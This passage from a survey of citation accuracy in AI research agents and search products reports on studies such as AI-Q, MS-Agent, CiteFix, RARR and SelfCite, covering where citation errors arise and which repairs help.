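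Every combination would need to be tested on the same questions, including those a model would normally refuse to answer. Otherwise, as in *EXPERTQA*, one method could seem to give better evidence because it skipped the questions with the poorest sources.

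## Research agents that search, summarise and write in stages

The systems in the experiments so far took at most a few steps to answer a question, but a research agent may take dozens. It receives a broad question, such as how Japan's market for older consumers will develop up to 2050, and returns a long report with links. To produce the report, it searches repeatedly, summarises what it finds and rewrites its drafts. It therefore finds some evidence before writing a given sentence and some afterwards.

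### From web page to report

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, studied three open-source systems, AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In May 2026 these held the top three places among open systems on a test called DeepResearch Bench. Each system divides the work among several agents, which are language models with their own instructions and inputs. The main roles are the same in all three:

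1. A **searcher** reduces web pages to extracts or short summaries.
2. A **researcher** combines material from several searches into notes with sources.
3. An **orchestrator** hands out the work and assembles the final report.

AI-Q also has a planner that drafts an outline. MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the report one chapter at a time for the orchestrator to edit. LongCat-DeepResearch, from the Chinese company Meituan, divides planning, research and editing in a similar way, according to *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026).

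The orchestrator has evidence in its context when it writes, as in retrieve-and-read, but that evidence is mostly other models' notes. The order of retrieval and writing is also less clear. MS-Agent's orchestrator plans the report before any search, so the outline comes from the model's memory. TrajectoryKit can do more research between drafts, so a sentence can be written before the source it cites is found.

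Citations also pass from one agent to the next. A researcher agent attaches a link to a sentence in its notes, and the orchestrator rewrites the sentence and is supposed to keep the link. The linked source may no longer support the new wording, or the link may disappear.

### Four kinds of error

To find out where citations go wrong, Hirsch and colleagues judged each agent against its own inputs. They ran the systems on 20 questions and sampled 110 to 200 pieces of text for most roles, leaving out sentences that needed no citation. GPT-5 mini then put each sentence through four tests and stopped at the first failure:

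1. Do the agent's inputs support the whole sentence? If not, the error is a **hallucination**.
2. Do the inputs that have citations support it without the others? If not, the error is **uncited input reliance**.
3. Does the sentence have a citation? If not, the error is **uncited output**.
4. Did the agent carry over enough of the inputs' citations to support the sentence? If not, the error is **insufficient citations**.

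Suppose a researcher's note on the Elsby bridge cites the town history for the opening year and the council's notice for the weight limit, but mentions a steel deck without a citation. The orchestrator could then make any of the four errors.

| Error | What the orchestrator writes | What the reader gets |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | The bridge opened in May 1931, citing the town history | Usually incomplete evidence, or a missing citation if there is no link |
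| Uncited input reliance | The bridge has a steel deck | A missing citation, or incomplete evidence if the orchestrator adds an unsuitable link |
| Uncited output | The weight limit, with no link | A missing citation |
| Insufficient citations | The opening year and the weight limit, citing only the town history | Incomplete evidence |

Only the last two errors each match a single failure. The tests stop at the first failure, so an invented sentence with no link counts only as a hallucination, and the figures for uncited output undercount missing citations.

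A hallucination in this sense can still be supported by the cited source. In one AI-Q report, the orchestrator described a Japanese study of what consumers would pay for safer food and added points that were not in its notes. The cited page discussed some of these points, which suggests that the model remembered the study from training.

To check the automatic labels, graduate students labelled 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two students labelled each sentence independently, with a kappa of 0.71 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect), and a third settled disagreements. The automatic label matched the final human label for 76% of sentences, with a kappa of 0.62. The automatic judge and the students also chose the same supporting input sentences in 75% of the relevant cases. This agreement is good enough to find large differences between agents, but the judge's errors could account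 for a gap of a few points. The check did not cover the other two systems.

### Where the errors arise

The table shows the share of sampled text with an error.

| Role | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher, extracts | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Planner | 22.0% | – | – |
| Researcher | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Reporter | – | 61.6% | – |
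| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Agents that summarised one page at a time made few errors, but the error rate was far higher for AI-Q's searcher, which summarises up to three pages at once. Buchmann and Gurevych found a similar weakness in single models, whose citations were much less complete when an answer needed several documents. However, the three agent systems used different models to write the summaries, so the number of pages may not explain the whole gap between them.

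The kind of error also differed between roles. Hallucinations made up 79% of the errors by AI-Q's researcher but 31% of those by its orchestrator. In MS-Agent, they made up 92% for the researcher and none for the orchestrator. Both systems use stronger models for the orchestrator. In AI-Q, for example, the orchestrator uses GPT-5.2, while a small open model writes the research notes. TrajectoryKit uses one small model, gpt-oss-20b, in every role, and most of the errors in each role were hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues therefore suspect that a model's strength matters more than its role, though they did not swap models to test this.

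An error in a note affects the final report only if the orchestrator uses that note. The study therefore also traced badly cited sentences in the final reports back to the stage where the error began. The trace stopped at the orchestrator if it had introduced an error, and otherwise moved to the note behind the sentence and repeated the tests. In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors began with the orchestrator and 14.8% with the researcher, even though the researcher had the higher error rate. In MS-Agent, 52.6% began with the orchestrator and the rest with the reporter, while in TrajectoryKit all of them began with the orchestrator.

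The orchestrator's share is large partly because of the direction of the trace. If a researcher invents a fact and the orchestrator then drops the link, the fault is traced only to the orchestrator. Restoring the link would expose the researcher's error.

Still, the trace shows that uncited output made up 48% of the errors by AI-Q's orchestrator, so it often left out a citation that was in its notes. In one report, it wrote that Warren Buffett's company Berkshire expected to keep most of its major holdings regardless of their price. The note linked to the company's 1992 letter to shareholders, but the report left the claim uncited, as also happened in *EXPERTQA*.

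Other errors passed through every stage into the final report. One AI-Q searcher summarised articles about a new coordination office in the US Space Force and invented a plan to share its tracking data with civilian users. The researcher repeated the plan and attached the articles' links, and the orchestrator included a plan for shared databases in the report with the same links. The cited articles are real and on the right subject, but they do not support the claim. Post-hoc attribution often produces the same kind of incomplete evidence, although in this case the search came before the writing.

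Citation recall for the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited the code of an internal note instead of a web page, and the researchers ignored such citations because they are useless to a reader. TrajectoryKit's orchestrator often invented a precise statistic and attached it to a source that did not contain it.

### Two small changes to AI-Q

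Hirsch and colleagues tried two changes on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with extracts from the pages they cited, so the orchestrator wrote from text much closer to the sources. The second kept the notes and added a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations."

| Version | Citation recall | Citation precision | Report quality |
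|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 64.5% | 87.6% | 52.6 |
| Extracts instead of notes | 69.7% | 94.1% | 52.4 |
| Added instruction | 69.6% | 91.0% | 52.6 |

Both changes raised recall by about five points without making the reports noticeably worse. The standard errors for recall are three to four points, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

The added instruction affected missing citations more than is apparent from the recall figures. Uncited output fell from 48% to 13% of the orchestrator's errors. But all citation errors together fell only from 70% to 60%, so the combined share of uncited input reliance and insufficient citations must have risen from 22% to 47%.

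Combining these shares with the recall figures gives a rough estimate of the change, because the original error shares come from the 20-question test. Uncited output fell from about 14% to about 3% of all sentences that needed a citation, while the other two citation errors rose from about 7% to about 11%. That rise seems to have offset more than a third of the reduction in uncited output, perhaps because some sentences that gained a citation still lacked full support.

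### Searching more and reading more

A research agent can gather more evidence by searching more often or by reading more of each source. Two 2026 studies tested these separately and got opposite results.

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models answer research questions from a pool of 130. A program paired each claim with its links, and a language model checked whether each linked page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. For two of the models, the researchers also varied the limit on tool calls, mostly searches and page visits.

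| Limit on tool calls | GPT-5.4, claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6, claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

At every limit, at least 92% of the pages the agents cited were relevant to the subject. Onweller and colleagues think the models were overloaded and mixed up facts from different sources. The figures for Opus are consistent with samples of fewer than 60 claims each, so its smaller drops may be due to chance.

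The scoring rule may also explain the extra unsupported claims. When a passage has one citation at the end, the program applies it to all the uncited sentences before it. If agents that search more also write longer passages between citations, some of the extra claims scored as unsupported may instead be missing citations. The study cannot separate these two problems. Its support scores also leave out reports with no valid citations, which were common among the open models. Llama 4 Maverick gave valid citations for only 30% of the questions, and Pixtral Large for 17%.

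*On-Device Deep Research at 4B* varied how much of each source an agent read. The agent used a model with 4 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Each of its 63 tasks came from a research paper, with the title and abstract as the question and the paper's references as the correct sources to cite. In one condition the agent received those references, and in the other it had to find sources in a collection of 1,062 documents that included them.

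With 400 characters of each source, the cited evidence supported 45% of claims when the agent searched for itself and 37% when it was given the right papers. With 1,500 characters, both figures rose to 58%. A second automatic judge also found a clear rise, to 61% and 65%. The rise may be due to the extra text's position in the paper as well as its length, since the first 400 characters are mostly title and abstract.

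Reading more text hardly changed the share of sentences without citations. When the agent did its own searching, 51% of sentences had no citation when it read 400 characters and 54% when it read 1,500. If each sentence is one claim and needs a citation, the fully supported share rose only from 22% (0.49 × 0.45) to 27% (0.46 × 0.58).

Reading more also did not help the agent cite the right papers. Its search found only 43% of them, and it cited more than 90% of those, so it cited about 40% of the right papers whichever length it read.

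### Audits of deployed products

Liu and colleagues' 2023 audit of search engines combined missing citations and incomplete evidence in one recall score. Later audits increasingly separate the two. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) proposes one measure of whether a reader can trace a claim to a source and another of whether the source supports the claim.

*Beyond Single-shot Writing* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested research agents on 266 questions. For each agent, it reported s, the support rate, and v, the share of all claims that were both cited and supported. Dividing v by s gives the approximate coverage, c. The table shows the results averaged over three sets of questions.

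| Agent | Coverage, c | Support rate, s | Fully supported share, v |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Deep Research (o4-mini) | 50% | 69% | 35% |
| LangChain Open Deep Research | 60% | 76% | 46% |
| DR Tulu | 76% | 69% | 53% |
| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | 83% | 74% | 62% |

OpenAI's agent left about 50% of its claims uncited and gave incomplete evidence for about 15%. Perplexity's agent left 17% uncited and gave incomplete evidence for 21%. The two commercial products therefore differed mainly in how many claims they cited. Their support rates were almost equal, so comparing only those rates would miss this difference. *ResearcherBench* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) had already found that commercial research agents combined "high faithfulness" with "low groundedness", its terms for a high s and a low v.

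These coverage figures are much lower than the 90% or more that most models reached in the 2026 clinical test. In that test, each answer had two or three sentences and the instructions required a quotation for every claim. Chen and colleagues split long reports into single facts and counted all of them, including those a reader might not want a source for. Strict counting probably explains some of the gap, but missing citations are evidently still common in long reports.

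Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, collected answers to 303 questions from public search and research products in August 2025. Among statements relevant to the question, the share that none of the listed sources supported was 12.5% for GPT-5's deep research mode, 53.6% for Gemini's and 97.5% for Perplexity's. This measure ignores which source a statement cites, so it does not count missing citations, but the average number of citations per statement gives some idea of how common they were. GPT-5's mode averaged 1.4, while Gemini's and Perplexity's averaged about 0.2, so at least three quarters of their statements had no citation. Many may not have needed one, since a language model judged most of these products' statements irrelevant to the question.

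Some of these results are hard to reconcile. Perplexity's reports averaged about six citations, and 58% of them pointed to a supporting source, yet almost none of the relevant statements had support. For both to be true, nearly all the supporting citations would have to be attached to irrelevant statements. The automatic judge agreed only moderately with people (correlation 0.62). The audit is better evidence that products differ widely than of any one product's exact rate.

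*What Drives AI Citations?* (2026) reports that 15.6% of Gemini's answers, 30.8% of ChatGPT's and 95.8% of Perplexity's had no links. The Perplexity figure is so far from Perplexity's results elsewhere that it may reflect how the answers were collected.

Other citations fail because the page does not exist. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, treated a dead link as invented if the Wayback Machine had no copy of the page. By this test, two deep research agents invented 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for eight models with simpler web search. Gemini's agent supplied nearly three quarters of the agents' links and invented 13.3% of its own, which pulled up their combined rate. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than most of the simpler systems, so research in several stages does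 not always lead to more invented links.

Even real sources often support only part of a claim. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), agents built on three Chinese models worked on unsolved biomedical questions. Of 4,649 citations to real publications, 37.4% supported the claim fully and 46.7% partly, while 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The judge checked only titles and abstracts, so it probably missed some support in the full papers.

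Revising a finished report can also remove citations. Chen and colleagues sent each agent its own report with the message "Please reflect on your current report and revise it." Perplexity's agent returned a report with no citations 68% of the time. OpenAI's agent removed some citations and made fewer supported claims. DR Tulu's citations changed much less, so agents can revise a report without losing most of its sources.

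## Repairs and what they reveal about the causes

Adding one sentence of instructions made AI-Q's orchestrator cite many more of its claims, which suggests that it had the links and was leaving them out. Other repairs can test explanations in the same way. If a repair supplies one thing, such as earlier evidence or a stricter format, and a failure then becomes less common, the lack of that thing was probably part of the cause. Most repairs change more than one thing, so few of these tests isolate a single cause.

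### Choosing evidence before each sentence

In ordinary retrieve-and-read, the model finishes a sentence and then either adds a citation or moves on. Slobodkin, Hirsch and colleagues (2024), in *Attribute First, then Generate*, reversed this order:

1. The model copies out the passages it will use.
2. It sorts them into groups, one for each sentence of the answer.
3. It writes a sentence from each group in turn, with its earlier sentences in the context.

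A program then cites each group for its sentence, so the model never has to write a citation. In a faster version, the model does steps 2 and 3 in one response. The table compares that version with the same model, Gemini, citing whole documents as it writes. People judged whether the citations fully supported each sentence.

| Task and method | Sentences without a citation | Support, judged by people | Cited text per sentence |
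|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, cited during writing | 26.9% | 87.6% | 2,153 tokens |
| Questions, evidence chosen first | 0.0% | 94.4% | 48 tokens |
| Summaries, cited during writing | 3.4% | 89.3% | 844 tokens |
| Summaries, evidence chosen first | 1.5% | 79.9% | 75 tokens |

For questions, choosing evidence before writing eliminated missing citations and improved support. The 87.6% support figure probably counts only cited sentences, because no more than about 73% of all sentences had a citation. If so, the share of all sentences that were fully supported rose from about 64% (0.731 × 0.876) to 94%, though the test had only 45 questions.

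The repair also had a program add the citations, which would have prevented omissions at any point, so it doesn't prove that models omit citations because they leave them until the end of the sentence. A better test would have the model choose its evidence first and still write its own citations.

On summaries, support fell, which shows that choosing evidence early doesn't guarantee that the model keeps to it. The system marked the chosen passages within the source text, so the model could still read the surrounding text and often added details from it. Of the 109 sentences that people judged unsupported, about 42% had partial support, and the missing details were often in the same source sentence as the marked passage or in the next one. Claude Opus 5 made a similar mistake in the clinical test, when it quoted the aspirin dose but not the week to start.

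With the extra steps, answering a question also took longer, about 10 seconds instead of 7, and writing a summary took about 50 seconds instead of 9. But people checked the evidence for the answers in 35 seconds instead of 59, because the cited passages were short.

### Enforcing the format

If models omit citations because they handle the format badly, forcing them to follow it should help. Yeginbergen and colleagues tested this with FullCite, a system that requires a document number and a word-for-word quotation after every claim. In its strictest version, a program tracks whether the model is writing a claim, a document number or a quotation, and allows only tokens that fit the format. Inside a quotation, it allows only tokens that match the source.

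The table shows how well Qwen3-8B found the right documents and passages, as F1 scores out of 100.

| Questions | Documents, instructions only | Documents, format enforced | Passages, instructions only | Passages, format enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASQA | 34 | 75 | 13 | 55 |
| *EXPERTQA* | 56 | 66 | 6 | 27 |
| Biomedical | 58 | 43 | 6 | 17 |

Format was therefore an obstacle for this model, especially in quoting the right passage, but it was not the only one. Even with the format enforced, most answers cited only a few of the relevant documents. On biomedical questions, Qwen found fewer of the right documents than before, and Gemma-3-12B's passage score fell from 29 to 21. The program can make a model cite something after every claim, but it cannot identify which documents should be cited.

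Enforcement also led to refusals. If the model fails to produce a valid answer after three retries, the system returns a message that it cannot answer from the documents. It refused about 40% of ASQA questions this way. On biomedical yes/no questions, the score for correct answers fell from 82 to 64. Yeginbergen and colleagues consider the 82 misleading because the model often answered these questions without citing anything. Readers still lose some correct answers, but the rest are easier to check.

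### Combining citations with attention and retrieval

A model may draw on a document without citing it. To look for signs of this, Buchmann and Gurevych built Citention, which scores every document in the context in three ways:

- **Generation:** how probable the model's citation of the document was, or zero if it didn't cite the document.
- **Attention:** how much the model drew on the document as it wrote. A model has many attention heads, each of which assigns weights to the earlier tokens. These weights control how much information the head takes from each token.
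- **Retrieval:** how well the document matches the question and answer, according to BM25 and Dragon.

Citention then adds up the scores for each document d:

M(d) = w₁M₁(d) + w₂M₂(d) + … + b

It learns the weights w and the constant b from training questions and cites the documents with the highest totals. The constant is the same for every document, so it doesn't affect their order.

Take the question about the coup in the capital of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, with invented scores and weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3:

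| Document | Generation | Attention | Retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report of the coup in Kinshasa | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.75 |
| Page naming Kinshasa as the capital | 0 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.33 |
| Unrelated page | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.18 |

The model cited only the report, but the page about the capital comes second when the ranking includes the other scores. A system that cites the top two documents would give complete evidence.

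The gains were large on MuSiQue, where each answer needs two to four documents. The table shows the average percentage of these documents that each method cited.

| Model | Own citations | With attention | With retrieval | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3 | 76.8 | 77.2 | 80.9 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 49.1 | 73.3 | 75.4 | 79.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.0 | 80.0 | 82.4 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.1 | 83.7 | 84.6 | 85.4 |

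Attention added between 8 and 24 points, so the models' internal activity contained information about sources that their citations left out. But some of the gain came from Citention always citing one document more than the answer needed, which partly offsets the models' tendency to cite too few. The researchers could separate the two effects by ranking all the documents, including those a model left out, by the model's probability of citing them, then taking as many from the top as Citention cited.

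Retrieval helped slightly more than attention, although it uses no information from inside the model. Attention helped most with the document that contained the answer, which models already cited fairly well. Dragon did best on documents earlier in the chain, such as the page about the capital, probably because it also had the question.

Attention was more useful for long answers. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised government reports, its own citations supported 59.0% of its sentences. The best attention method raised this to 85.0%, compared with 81.6% for BM25. Attention methods require access to the model's internals, so outside researchers cannot use them on closed models such as GPT-5.2.

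### Choosing the citations again

*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) checked the facts that a commercial system's citations did not support. With the system's standard model, about 80% of these facts were in another document the system had retrieved. With three other models, the share ranged from 67% to 91%. For most of the unsupported facts, the system had therefore cited the wrong document rather than invented the fact.

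CiteFix keeps the text and the number of citations the same, and replaces each citation with the retrieved document that best matches the statement. One version mainly counts shared words, which takes about 0.015 seconds per statement. It raised the share of correctly cited facts by 13.6% relative to the original. After correction, about a third of the remaining unsupported facts had the wrong citation, and the rest were invented. If the number of invented facts stayed the same, the number of unsupported facts fell by about 70%.

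In another version, the model that wrote the answers also chose the new citations, one statement at a time. This comes close to the clean test of citation timing that has been missing, because the model, text and documents were the same. The share of correctly cited facts rose by 7%, which suggests that citing afterwards was slightly better. However, the model had an easier task, since it only had to return a document number, and the test used just 50 questions. In the *LongCite* experiment, GLM-4 cited better during writing. The better time to cite may depend on the model and the task setup.

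Correction can also make citations worse. Matching by shared words lowered the share of correctly cited facts by about 4% for a newer model that already cited well. CiteFix cannot repair missing citations, because it splits answers at existing citations and never adds new ones.

### Changing the claim

When a search after writing returns incomplete evidence, the search may have missed a better source, or the claim itself may be wrong. Gao, Dai and colleagues (2022), in *RARR*, addressed the second possibility by editing the claim. (Luyu Gao led this work, and Tianyu Gao led the work on ALCE.) Their system works as follows:

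1. A language model writes questions that cover each checkable part of the answer.
2. The system searches Google for each question and keeps the best four-sentence extract.
3. The model checks whether the answer and the extract agree on that question.
4. If they disagree, it edits the answer and changes as little as possible.

People judged how many sentences had full support before and after editing, using the same evidence both times. They also judged whether the edited text kept its original intent.

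| Text | Full support before | Full support after | Intent kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual answers | 35.4% | 43.4% | 90.0% |
| Reasoning steps | 24.5% | 31.5% | 92.6% |
| Replies in a conversation | 13.2% | 28.3% | 95.6% |

The evidence didn't change, so the gains of 7 to 15 points came from changing the claims. Some of the evidence was therefore incomplete because no better search could have supported the original claims. But more than half of the sentences still lacked full support after the changes. When the researchers edited 30 factual answers by hand until every sentence was fully supported, they had to change only about 12% of the text. Most of the claims were evidently close to something that a source supports, and RARR often failed to find that source or make the right edit.

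A system can raise support much further by keeping less of the answer. An earlier editor, EFEC, raised full support for the reasoning steps from 24.5% to 51.7%, but it often cut texts down to a single sentence and kept the original intent of only 6% of them.

The wording of RARR's search queries also affected which errors it found. One answer claimed that California produces the most peaches of any US state. A search with the sentence itself returned an article that repeated the claim, while a search with the question "Which state produces the most peaches?" returned a newer article that named South Carolina. A query made from the claim tends to find pages that agree with it, even if they are out of date. In the factual answers, sentence queries gave better support before editing (49.1% against 45.6%, by an automatic judge), but question queries gave better support afterwards (54.9% against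 52.1%).

Some edits introduced new errors. In one answer, RARR changed a television series' original network from NBC to MeTV, a channel that shows repeats. In another, it correctly changed the number of fingers on each of Homer Simpson's hands from five to four, but left the conclusion that he needs only one hand to count to five. Editing made the short factual answers about 5% more accurate, but lowered accuracy on the reasoning questions by up to 2.6%. RARR also tends to keep claims it cannot support. *Decomposing and Revising What Language Models Generate* extends the approach by breaking up the answer before revising it.

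### Training models to cite

For *LongCite*, Zhang and colleagues trained two models on about 45,000 answers that other language models had written with citations to individual sentences. The training raised Llama-3.1-8B's citation F1 from 19.7 with prompting to 72.0, compared with 65.6 for GPT-4o. The gain came mostly from better citations, since Xu and colleagues found that the trained models still left many sentences uncited.

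Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, improved the model further without any human labels. They scored each set of citations by how it affected the probability that the model would write the same claim:

reward = log p(claim | only the cited text) − log p(claim | everything except the cited text)

The reward is high if the cited text is enough to produce the claim and the rest of the context is not. In the Elsby example, the reward would be low if the model cited only the newspaper report for its sentence about the flood and the steel deck. The report doesn't mention the deck, and the uncited town history covers the whole sentence. Citing the town history instead would raise the reward.

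The researchers had the model generate ten sets of citations for each finished statement and kept the set with the highest reward. This raised citation F1 from 73.8 to 77.5 without changing the text. Training the model to prefer such citations, then choosing the best of ten again, raised F1 to 79.1. Averaged over the five tasks, recall rose from 70.3 to 76.1 and precision from 84.6 to 88.1. Recall on HotpotQA's multi-document questions rose from 60.8 to 69.4, one of the largest gains.

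These results are further evidence that a model's probabilities contain information about its sources that its citations leave out. Chuang and colleagues also tested ContextCite, a method that removes random parts of the context and measures how the probability of each statement changes. On Llama-3.1-8B without citation training, ContextCite's citations had an F1 of 68.9 with 256 such removals, compared with 19.7 for the citations the model wrote itself. Much of that gap may come from the model's trouble with the citation format. The 256 extra runs also take a lot of compute, and the approach may work poorly for facts the model remembers from training, because removing the evidence would hardly change the probability of the claim.

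Training can also improve a model's search for sources after the text is written. In *AttriCite*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) hid a citation in a finished scientific passage and had a 4-billion-parameter model search for the cited paper, with a reward of 1 for finding it and 0 for choosing any other. Training on only 350 passages raised the model's success rate on test passages from 49.4% to 59.8%. The researchers had kept only passages for which at least one query built from the text returned the cited paper near the top of the results, so the model still missed about 40% of the papers it could have found. Some of the other papers it chose may also have supported the passage.

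### What the repairs imply about timing

Missing citations seem to depend less on when the system retrieves evidence than on whether the model or a program attaches the citations. Slobodkin and colleagues' program eliminated nearly all missing citations using evidence chosen before writing, and the post-hoc programs in *EXPERTQA* eliminated all of them using evidence found afterwards.

A system can also retrieve documents before writing and add citations afterward. CiteFix, Citention and the best-of-ten method in *SelfCite* all choose citations for finished text from documents already in the context, and all three usually improve the citations. Many of the poor citations in retrieve-and-read therefore come from how the model picks a source, and a later step can correct that choice.

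Retrieval timing matters more for incomplete evidence, because it determines whether the evidence can influence the wording of the claim. A post-hoc system normally doesn't reword a claim after finding evidence. RARR does, and its gains of 7 to 15 points give a rough idea of how much this can help. The true effect could be larger, since RARR edited only where it found a disagreement and sometimes edited wrongly. Weak searching probably explains much of the remaining problem. In *AttriCite*, the model often missed papers that a suitable query would have found.

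### When one failure replaces the other

Slobodkin and colleagues also tried adding citations after writing, with a search adapted from RARR. Gemini wrote its answers from the documents in both cases, so the evidence could influence the wording either way. If their automatic score counts uncited sentences as unsupported, the results on questions work out as follows:

| | Cited during writing | Cited afterwards |
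|---|---|---|
| Coverage, c | 73% | 90% |
| Support rate, s | 68% | 56% |
| Fully supported share, v | 50% | 50% |

Citing after writing reduced missing citations by nearly two thirds, but cases of incomplete evidence rose by almost as much. TRUE judged the citations, and its short input limit probably made it miss some support in the whole documents that Gemini cited during writing. The human ratings also suggest that TRUE missed support there. With a better judge, citing during writing might have scored better than citing afterwards.

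Much the same happened in AI-Q after the added instruction. FullCite replaced some missing citations with refusals. Training a model on people's preferences about which sentences need a citation could have a similar effect, because it teaches the model where to cite but not which source to choose. Splitting claims before a search can help find more evidence, but a fragment that has lost its context may lead to the wrong source.

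Repairs that improve the evidence for claims the model already cites are less likely to cause this trade-off. For example, the stricter quotation prompt in the clinical test raised support with little change in coverage for most models. CiteFix cannot lower coverage because it keeps the same number of citations for every statement.
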